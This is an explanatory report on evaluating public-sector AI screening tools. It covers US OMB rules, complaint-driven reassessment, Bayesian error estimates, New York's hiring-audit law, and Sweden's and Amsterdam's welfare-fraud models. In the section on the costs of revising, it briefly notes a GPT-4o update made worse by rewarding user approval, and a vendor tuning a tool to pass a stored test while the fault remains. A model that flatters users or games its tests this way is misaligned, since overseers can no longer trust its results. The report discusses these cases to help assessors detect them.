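US federal agencies also have binding instructions. In April 2025, the White House's budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. The term covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, even if a person oversees the decision. Fraud detection in government services is presumed to be high-impact when an agency relies on it in this way. An agency might try to avoid the label by arguing that its staff do the investigating and the system's flags are only a starting point.

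For high-impact uses, agencies must give end users and the public an option to submit feedback "where appropriate", and must use that feedback in their decisions about the AI. The memorandum suggests watching people use the system, asking for public comments, surveying people after they have dealt with the agency, and holding public meetings. These methods are recommendations, so an agency could use a comment form alone. Agencies must also monitor high-impact systems and, "when appropriate", give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

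Several exemptions weaken these rules. The rules don't apply to the intelligence agencies, and small, short pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must normally publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using the systems that didn't comply. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported mixed results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the compliance entries for its 90 high-impact uses already in operation. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. NASA was still developing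 monitoring procedures for its only high-impact use.

The Department of Energy had reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the practices. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, hadn't posted updated inventories or replied to FedScoop. The published entries can show whether an agency reports having a feedback option, but an assessor would need the comments and the agency's responses to judge whether the option works.

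## Revising the assessment when feedback arrives

Feedback can improve a trustworthiness assessment only if somebody connects it to a statement in the assessment and checks whether that statement is still true. A benefits agency could answer every complaint and correct every mistaken decision without ever revising its assessment of the screening tool.

### One complaint, from receipt to reply

Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis claims sickness benefit for the third time in a year. The tool flags her application, a case handler stops her payments, and she complains. Her illness comes and goes, and she suspects that the tool treats the gaps between her claims as a sign of fraud.

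The agency first has to receive the complaint in a usable form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting faults in AI and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. People who report faults want short forms, but those who handle the reports want full details. Developers said they need to know the model's version, where the person was and how they reached the model, but most systems asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box. The researchers' own reporting tool has six required questions and shows others depending on the first answers. A claimant wouldn't know the screening tool's version number, so the agency should add it from its logs.

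Someone then sorts the complaint. The stopped payments are urgent and go to the appeals team, while the suspicion about the tool goes to the assessor. The categories on a feedback form can affect which problems reach either of them. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* and found that eight had no way to give feedback on their AI features. Where products offered a list of problems to choose from, it always covered output quality, such as accuracy, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content.

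To check the woman's suspicion, the assessor can enter her application into a test copy of the tool, then enter it again without the gaps. If the flag disappears, the gaps probably caused it. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes keeping such tests in a "Participation Ledger", which links each report to a test, the change that followed, and the test results before and after. The agency could rerun the test on every later version to check that no update had brought the fault back. Mushkani has specified the ledger's format but has not tried it in a working public service.

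The test can't show how many people the fault affects, so the assessor looks for a claim in the assessment that the complaint puts in doubt. For example, the assessment might claim that the tool wrongly flags no more than 5 per cent of honest applicants with recurring illnesses. The assessor can check such a claim on a random sample. If there is no such claim, the assessment has a gap.

If the sample shows that the claim is false, the assessor revises the verdict so that the stated use no longer includes applicants with recurring illnesses. The agency could then send those applications straight to case handlers until the vendor corrects the fault. It should also look for other people the tool flagged for the same reason, since most of them won't have complained.

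Finally, the agency replies to the woman. It should tell her whether the tool flagged her, what the check found, and what has changed or why nothing has. Some of the 13 eBay users whom Frik and colleagues interviewed doubted that companies read feedback or fix the problems. A thank-you message in the researchers' prototype made several interviewees think the company would take their feedback seriously. A company that ignores feedback could create the same impression with such a message, so an assessor should look for replies that describe a result.

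### Reassessment triggers

The woman's complaint led to a reassessment because somebody chose to pursue it. A reassessment trigger removes that choice.

| Trigger | Why the old evidence may no longer hold | Possible rule for the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The tests describe the previous version | Rerun all stored tests before switching to a new version |
| New user group | The user study involved different people | Repeat the study before temporary staff start using the tool |
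| Threshold crossed | Results in use contradict a claim in the assessment | Reopen if a random check puts wrong flags above the limit |
| Serious incident | One case may reveal a harm that nobody had considered | Reopen within five working days if a wrong flag contributes to an eviction |
| Outside change | The test data no longer resemble current applications | Reopen when the rules on medical certificates change |

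The Council of Europe's HUDERIA guidance includes such a process, called iterative review. The team plans how it will monitor and reassess the system in each phase of its life, until the organisation retires it. Some reasons for reassessment come from the system itself, including new data, design changes, security weaknesses and events that cause harm. Others come from outside it, such as a new law or a change in people's behaviour. An agency that watches only for software updates would miss these outside changes. For example, if doctors started recording illnesses differently, an AI tool that relies on their records could become less accurate without any change to its code.

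HUDERIA leaves the exact thresholds and triggers to the team, and suggests reassessing more often where conditions change quickly. That flexibility suits guidance for many kinds of system, but the agency should settle the details before launch, along with the weights for combining ratings. It should write down each threshold, how to measure it, and who has to act by when. A reassessment may still leave the verdict unchanged.

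### Combining old and new results

Suppose the pre-launch test covered 400 honest applicants with recurring illnesses, and the tool wrongly flagged 12 of them. After the woman's complaint, reviewers check a random sample of 300 such applicants from live use and find 24 wrong flags. The assessment's limit for wrong flags is 5 per cent.

The assessor could combine these results by Bayesian updating, starting with a range of plausible error rates and adjusting it as evidence arrives. A Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), can describe that range. Under Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. Each error adds 1 to *a*, each correct result adds 1 to *b*, and the mean estimate is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). The 12 errors and 388 correct results in the pre-launch test change Beta(1, 1) to Beta(13, 389), which has a mean of 13 ÷ 402, or 3.2 per cent.

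| Evidence | Distribution | Mean error rate | Probability that the rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-launch test (12 in 400) | Beta(13, 389) | 3.2% | 4% |
| Both sets pooled (36 in 700) | Beta(37, 665) | 5.3% | 61% |
| Live check alone (24 in 300) | Beta(25, 277) | 8.3% | 99% |

The pooled estimate is just over the limit, and a manager might call it borderline. The live results alone leave little doubt that the rate is above the limit. If the agency's trigger required a 90 per cent probability that the rate was above 5 per cent, the live results would reopen the assessment but the pooled results would not.

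Pooling all 700 results assumes that the error rate was the same in the test and in live use, which is hard to believe here. If the rate had stayed the same, a gap as wide as the one between 3 and 8 per cent would arise by chance less than one time in 100. Pooling can also hide a breach. If reviewers had found 20 wrong flags instead of 24, the pooled mean would have been 4.7 per cent, within the limit, while the live results alone would have given 7.0 per cent.

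An assessor should discount old results if the vendor has changed the model, if the applicants are different, or if the old test measured something else. One way to do this is to multiply the old counts by a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which gives Beta(25 + 12*w*, 277 + 388*w*). The mean is 6.2 per cent if the old results count for half, and 7.0 per cent if they count for a quarter. The assessor should either fix the weight in advance or publish the estimates for several weights. In this example, the mean is above 5 per cent whatever the weight. If the model, the applicants and the method are the same and the two sets of results are similar, pooling them at full weight is better because it makes the estimate more precise.

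The live figure may be higher because the tool got worse, or because reviewers who contact claimants and doctors discover wrong flags that the vendor missed by relying on old files. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes the same difficulty. When its researchers repeated earlier audits of TikTok's recommendations, the overall findings changed significantly. The paper attributes the poor reproducibility to both the platform and the audits' methods, and notes that changing the metric alone could lead to completely different findings. The agency can separate a change in the tool from the effect of the new review method by having its reviewers use that method to recheck some of the original 400 cases.

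### Complaints about values or purpose

The woman might also object to an agency using software to look for fraud among people who are ill. Cutting the error rate to 1 per cent wouldn't answer that objection. The assessor can test any factual assertions she makes, such as that flagged applicants give up valid claims, but has to refer the rest of the objection to whoever has authority over the tool's purpose.

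Parliament usually sets the powers of an agency that runs a public benefit, and the agency's leaders decide whether to use the AI tool within those powers. Courts and regulators can rule on whether that use is lawful. The assessor should record any objection to the tool's use, who decided how to respond and why. Under HUDERIA, a team can return to the "zero questions", including whether AI suits the problem at all, even after the system is in use.

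Companies often keep this authority for themselves. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. The company compared their rankings with those of a model that applied its Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and the disagreements were mostly on topics such as political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility.

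The participants had some influence, but OpenAI made the decisions through internal review and didn't check its final proposals with them. It had a reason not to adopt their preferences automatically. People who judge one answer at a time can't see risks such as large-scale political manipulation. But a company could use that argument to overrule the public on almost anything, so it should publish its reasons for each rejection.

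Mushkani's ledger would give affected people some power through "Capability Vouchers", which authorised community representatives could use to ask for a pause in one of the system's functions or to set conditions on it. A voucher has force only if the organisation has agreed to honour it, for example in its contract with the vendor.

### Whether feedback changes anything

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a system much like the screening tool. It introduced machine learning in 2013 to give applicants risk scores, and a high score triggered an investigation. The criticism and the agency's responses are well documented:

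- **2018:** ISF, the agency's independent supervisor, concluded that the algorithm for a parental benefit didn't treat applicants equally. The agency rejected this conclusion and questioned the analysis, according to Lighthouse Reports (2024), a group of investigative journalists.
- **2020:** The agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal.
- **November 2024:** Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, working from the data behind the 2018 report, found that the system disproportionately and wrongly flagged groups including women, people with foreign backgrounds and low earners. Amnesty International called for the agency to stop using it.
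- **June 2025:** Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into checks on a benefit for parents who stay home with sick children.
- **Summer 2025:** The agency withdrew the model, a little over a month before it replied to IMY on 5 September.
- **November 2025:** IMY closed the case because the use it had meant to examine had ended (IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025)).

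The sequence suggests that outside pressure contributed to the withdrawal, but the agency gave other reasons. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* quotes a spokesperson who said the agency had suspended the model to assess whether it complied with the AI Act. The agency had no plans to bring the model back because it now received data on absences from employers. The critics got the result they wanted about seven years after the first finding of unequal treatment. However, IMY closed its case without deciding whether the model had been lawful, so other agencies had no ruling to learn from.

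Larger collections of cases contain few clear responses. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which is based mostly on news reports. Only 48 had a report tagged as a response, and 97 per cent of those reports didn't meet the database's own definition of an official response. Many recorded the reactions of victims or lawmakers. In the few official responses, companies said they intended to improve but didn't explain what they would do differently. The researchers also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do. But the database began tagging responses only in 2023, and it would miss fixes that companies made without telling anyone.

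Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a broader definition of a response that includes lawsuits, fines and restrictions on a system. They took 9,705 entries from three incident databases and used language models to help classify the responses in 6,893 of them. Only 288 of roughly 24,000 labels were for denial or avoidance. The label required an explicit refusal or a report of avoidance, and journalists seldom report on a company doing nothing, so the low count doesn't show that companies rarely avoid responsibility.

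The labels also don't show whether anyone carried out a promised change or whether it worked. For example, Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot invented a refund policy, but the payment isn't evidence that the airline corrected the chatbot.

Even projects designed around participation often leave its effects unclear. Mushkani examined the documents of four urban AI projects and found that three only partly linked people's contributions to changes in the system, while the fourth didn't link them at all. Mushkani (2026) also mapped 131 participatory AI projects in *Voices in the Loop*. According to the records, people participated in defining the problem in 85 projects and in governance in 72, but in model training in only 16 and model development in nine. These figures cover projects with public documentation, mostly in English or German, and participants may have had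 unrecorded influence.

*Co-Producing AI* (2025) reports that most participatory efforts are limited and experts often keep control of governance after launch. The 72 governance projects don't necessarily contradict this, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions. Mushkani recommends that every record state who took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced and how. The report on the Friesland inspection came close to this standard by listing the changes the province made in response.

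### The costs of revising

Repeated requests for feedback wear people out. If the agency consulted claimants about every software update, those with the least energy would probably drop out first. Mushkani warns that detailed record-keeping could make participation more burdensome, and proposes credits that an organisation could exchange for payment when a contributed test proves useful again. But payment could also attract low-quality contributions. The agency can reduce the burden by rerunning stored tests and consulting people only when it has a new question.

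Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Suppose the true rate of wrong flags is 4 per cent, within the 5 per cent limit, and the agency checks 300 honest applicants with recurring illnesses every month. The rate in the sample will exceed the limit by chance in about 15 per cent of months. If the agency reopened the assessment each time, it would have about an 85 per cent chance of at least one unnecessary reassessment in a year.

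A stricter trigger, requiring a 90 per cent probability that the rate is above the limit, would need at least 20 wrong flags in a month's sample. It would reduce false alarms to about 2 per cent of months, but if the true rate rose to 6 per cent, it would detect the problem in only about 35 per cent of months, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler trigger. The agency could use the simpler trigger to order a larger sample and the stricter one to reopen the assessment. At an hour per applicant, monthly checks would occupy about two full-time reviewers, so quarterly checks may be more realistic.

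A developer can also tune a system to please the people who complain. OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed how rewarding users' approval can make a model worse. The screening tool's vendor might stop it flagging people with three claims in a year, which would satisfy the woman with multiple sclerosis but not someone with five claims. The tool could then pass her stored test even though the underlying fault remained. To detect this, the assessor should test variations of her application that the vendor hasn't seen, and keep checking random samples that include people who never complained.

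### The proposal for continuous trust

Periodic reassessment leaves intervals in which nobody is checking the system. Fettke and Reisig (2026), in *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, propose that outsiders check a system's processes as they happen. The organisation would promptly send these outsiders logs or other data, which they would compare with a formal model of how the work should proceed. The proposal concerns trustworthiness rather than trust, despite the name "continuous trust".

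Their example is a shop's refund department with three employees. Eve and Bob may decide claims about hats, and Bob and Leo may decide claims about shirts. Nobody may handle their own claim, each claim may pass to another employee only once, and every claim must end in approval or rejection. If Leo takes on a claim about a hat, an observer can see from the log that this breaks the rules and object before Leo decides it.

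Fettke and Reisig distinguish between what happens in the world, what observers record and what the model allows. A process can appear in one, two or all three, which gives seven combinations, and only a process that appears in all three is ideal. If someone approved their own claim and nobody recorded it, the approval would have happened without being recorded or allowed by the model. Continuous checking would miss it, so the method depends on complete and accurate logs.

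For the screening tool, the model could include a rule that case handlers must open a claimant's file before refusing a claim. An outside body with access to the live log could then spot a refusal made four seconds after a flag and query it before the claimant missed a payment. This check would not have helped the woman with multiple sclerosis if the handler had opened her file, followed every rule and still accepted the flag. Continuous checking can detect only breaches of existing rules, so the agency would still need complaints to find out which rules are missing. Fettke and Reisig have worked through the refund example on paper, but the tools to apply the idea in practice don't exist yet.

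## Technical audits compared with human-centric evaluation

An auditor with the right data can check thousands of an AI system's decisions without speaking to any users or affected people. New York City requires one such technical audit for hiring software. Employers must publish the results, so researchers have been able to study how well the audits work.

### The bias audit in New York City's hiring law

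New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. Employers must also tell candidates that they use it. Enforcement began in July 2023, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest group's rate. New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* calls the result the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example.

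| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 |

If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *The Rules of the City of New York* requires the auditor to do these calculations by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, since a tool could treat women and Black applicants well on average but not Black women.

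US regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In a hypothetical example in the city's rules, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" puts 75 per cent of Hispanic men above the median but only 25 per cent of Asian women, which gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and still comply with Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws might apply.

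PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026) assessed a hiring tool for the accounting firm by comparing selection rates across groups of applicants. Women's selection rate was 0.97 times men's. Asian applicants, about half of those whose race was known, had a selection rate of 70.27 per cent, which was 0.81 times the 86.22 per cent rate for applicants of two or more races. The audit can't show why the rates differ. Asian applicants may have applied for more competitive jobs, or the selection criteria may have put them at a disadvantage. PwC hadn't yet deployed the tool, so the auditor used past applications. It is unclear from the published summary whether the tool assessed those applications or the pass rates came from the firm's earlier process.

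### What the impact ratio leaves out

An impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool chooses good employees. A tool that picked applicants at random would usually have an impact ratio close to 1 for every large group. Gerchick and colleagues found that some audits used invented applicants with randomly generated scores, and others used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Such results would look fair whatever the real tool did. Most audit reports used real applications, but the law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit based on few or none of its own decisions.

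The required calculations also leave out age, disability and pregnancy. If the tool rejected a deaf applicant after a video interview, the figures would count her as one more rejection, with no sign that the format was the problem. If she gave up before submitting the interview, she might not appear in them at all. An auditor can meet the city's requirements without talking to any applicants or recruiters.

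Missing data also weaken the audits. In 83 per cent of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the law excludes these people from the calculation. To see how much they could matter, Gerchick and colleagues considered what would happen if every unknown applicant belonged to the same group. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are unknown. The group's true selection rate could be as low as *s* ÷ (*a* + *x*), if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, or as high as (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*), if it selected them all.

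Adding 20 people of unknown sex to the example above would put the women's selection rate between 40 ÷ 120 and 60 ÷ 120, and their impact ratio between 0.67 and 1. Of the ratios the researchers could check this way, 70 per cent might have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

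### Compliance with the hiring law

Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, for the period from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Fifty-three per cent of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8.

A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, and *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from the resulting uncertainty. Even PwC, which published an audit, reserved the right to argue that the law doesn't apply to its tool.

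DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The law requires technical audits, but the department relied on complaints to discover violations, and 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

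DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. According to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. Better enforcement is therefore more likely than it was in 2025, but a bigger budget isn't evidence that more employers comply.

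### A flaw that patients couldn't have seen

New York's audits are weak partly because the law prescribes a narrow calculation. Data analysis can reveal much more. In 2019, researchers examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) explain in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated high costs as a sign of high need. But less money had historically been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses.

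If two patients are equally ill but hospitals usually spend $8,000 a year on one and $5,000 on the other, an algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher. The second will have to become sicker to reach the same score. A study of one such algorithm found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

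Interviews with patients would probably not have revealed the flaw. A patient may know that she didn't receive extra care without knowing how ill the people who received it were. The researchers saw the pattern because they could compare the scores and health of many patients.

An auditor who checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs would have missed the flaw too. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want auditors to establish who chose a system's objective and what alternatives they considered. They also want auditors to ask who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the consequences of its errors and who can contest a decision. Their own example shows that an auditor can detect a bad objective through data analysis if they have a separate measure of what the system is supposed to achieve. For the sickness-benefit tool, random checks of decisions could provide that measure.

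### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a real system much like the sickness-benefit tool, and both technical auditors and affected people examined it. Caseworkers in the city read each welfare application and pass the doubtful ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases.

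The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which makes it easier to see how each piece of information affects the score. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

Those records were a questionable guide to applicants in general. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

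### The Participation Council's advice to stop

In late 2021, city staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. They explained what data the model used, how they had tested it for bias and how it would change caseworkers' jobs. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, which gives the city's account, lists three objections:

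- Treating characteristics such as year of birth as risk factors for fraud was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data was disproportionate, because only a small share of applications had irregularities. The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 per cent.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city responded by removing variables that might discriminate and using fewer variables overall. Age is the only removed variable that either openresearch.amsterdam or the Pulitzer Center names. Amsterdam then continued the project, which its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved.

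### Four measures of fairness with opposite answers

The city then had to decide how to define fairness. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the original model and calculated four measures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. In the formulas, TP (true positives) is the number of people the model flagged correctly, FP (false positives) is the number it flagged wrongly, and TN (true negatives) is the number it correctly did not flag.

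| Measure | Formula | Question | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone in the group | What share of the group does the model flag? | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | FP ÷ (TP + FP) | When the model flags someone, how often is it wrong? | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | FP ÷ everyone in the group | What share of the whole group does the model wrongly flag? | 17.68% | 13.70% |
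| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | Of the people who don't need investigating, what share does the model flag? | 43.88% | 25.86% |

Three of these measures suggest that the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be wrong.

The measures give conflicting results because they use different denominators. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged about 530, 177 of them wrongly. Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged about 346, 137 of them wrongly. Wrong flags were more common among non-Dutch applicants but made up a smaller share of the flags they received. The percentages also imply that, by the city's labels, about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of Dutch applicants needed investigating. The model therefore wrongly flagged 177 of the roughly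 403 non-Dutch applicants who didn't need investigating, and 137 of the roughly 530 Dutch applicants who didn't.

The connection between the measures is:

false positive rate = share flagged × false discovery rate ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the group that is investigation-worthy. Suppose the city adjusted the model to flag 40 per cent of each group, with 35 per cent of the flags wrong in both. It would then wrongly flag 14 per cent of each group, so the first three measures would be equal across the groups. But with *p* at 60 per cent in one group and 47 per cent in the other, the false positive rates would be about 35 and 26 per cent. No model can make all four measures equal when *p* differs between the groups, unless it makes no wrong flags.

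The formula doesn't support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. A more accurate model would wrongly flag fewer people in both groups, which could narrow several gaps at once. All four measures in the table also rely on caseworkers' labels. If caseworkers had been too quick to label non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, every measure would count some wrong flags as correct.

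Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly across groups. That choice made sense for a system that could lead to investigators visiting people's homes, but it was a value judgement that the city couldn't derive from the data.

### Correcting the model

The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

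The model had no direct information on nationality or gender, so it must have relied on details that correlate with them. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Among applicants who had warranted investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse for applicants who hadn't warranted investigation. This weakened the link in the data between a migration background and a justified investigation.

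After reweighting, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western nationals, but the gap in their false discovery rates grew substantially. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. The city hadn't included parenthood in its bias analysis, so no one found the problem until Lighthouse Reports ran its own tests.

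### The 2023 pilot

Amsterdam then used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias reversed. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city and Lighthouse Reports give different accounts of the pilot.

| | The city | Lighthouse Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to August 2023, or April to July in the official register | June to August 2023 |
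| Performance | The model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives | The model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better at finding applications that needed one |
| Bias | The analysis was inconclusive | The earlier bias reappeared in the opposite direction |

The disagreement about performance may come from the comparison each side made. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. But according to the Pulitzer Center's account, which Lighthouse Reports helped produce, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, at least at the start. If there was no parallel review, both sides could compare the model only with results from an earlier period, when the applications may have been different.

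*Researchworthiness*, the official Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, still states that the model treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do. The entry was last changed in September 2025, but it describes the pilot as still under way, so these claims appear to predate the results.

The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose the pilot involved 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 82 of the men and 100 of the women. Women would then be 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 16 per cent of the time even if the model treated both sexes equally. With numbers like these, Lighthouse Reports could accurately report a difference that the city could rightly call inconclusive.

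Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold for flagging too low. A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations, but it might not have removed the new bias.

### The decision to end the project

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted to keep testing for about another year. The city council backed the decision the following April. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's contract.

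Ending the project left screening to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, criticised the decision to end the project for this reason. Asked about the caseworkers' bias, Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always called the existing system discriminatory.

openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in the project. The council did change the model's design, but its advice to stop had no immediate effect. The city ended the project 20 months later, after its own analysis had failed to rule out discrimination. The council had warned of discrimination before the city had test results for the model, although its specific example was age, and the tests found problems with nationality and gender after the city had removed age. If Amsterdam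 had followed the advice in March 2022, it would have avoided the pilot, but it might never have measured the caseworkers' bias.

### Which objections an auditor could test

An auditor could have measured part of what worried the council, but not all of it.

| Objection | What an auditor could measure | What the measurements couldn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Using age as a risk factor is discriminatory | Wrong flags in each age group, with and without the variable | Whether it is acceptable to suspect people because of their age, even if age helps to predict errors |
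| The use of personal data is disproportionate | How many irregularities the model finds and how many people it wrongly sends to investigators | How much intrusion is justified to find one irregularity |
| The city lacks transparency and democratic control | Nothing relevant in the model's outputs | Who should approve such a system, and when |

The third objection was partly justified. Elisabeth IJmker, an elected city councillor, learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. By then, the city had been working on it for years.

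Courts can decide some questions that can't be settled by measurement. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch government system for identifying possible welfare fraud. The court found that SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. A lower error rate wouldn't necessarily have made SyRI lawful.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but leave it in place for migrant women. An auditor could test that with enough data, though the groups become very small if the auditor also divides them by neighbourhood. De Zwart also doubted whether the city had any right to judge people by predictions from past behaviour, a question that bias tests cannot answer.

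### Comparing the two approaches

The table compares a typical technical audit with a typical human-centric evaluation.

| | Technical audit | Human-centric evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Can include every recorded decision and find small differences between large groups, but misses whatever nobody recorded | Can reveal misunderstandings, burdens and objections that aren't in the data, but only from the people who take part |
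| Repeatability | High if the auditor keeps the data, code and model version | Lower, because participants differ and learn, though fixed tasks and careful sampling help |
| Cost | Low for each rerun, but reliable outcomes can be expensive to collect | Rises with each participant and each round |
| Speed | Hours or days once the auditor has the data, which can take months to obtain | Usually weeks or months, though one complaint can reveal a fault at once |
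| Independence | At risk if the owner pays the auditor or controls the data | At risk if the owner chooses the participants and questions |
| Access | At least the ability to enter inputs and see outputs, and sometimes code and training data | Contact with users or affected people, who need to know that the system exists |

A technical audit can cover more than the model. *Applied and Filtered* used five years of real decisions by a public employment agency to track differences between groups through each stage of recruitment. It notes that little such evidence exists for public-sector systems in use. Many audits examine much less than they claim to. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of "systems" for diagnosing melanoma, a skin cancer, which measured only the model's performance. Models can perform much better alone than with users, as Bean and colleagues found with medical chatbots.

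A technical audit can be hard to repeat. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data. Some results differed from the published ones by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same.

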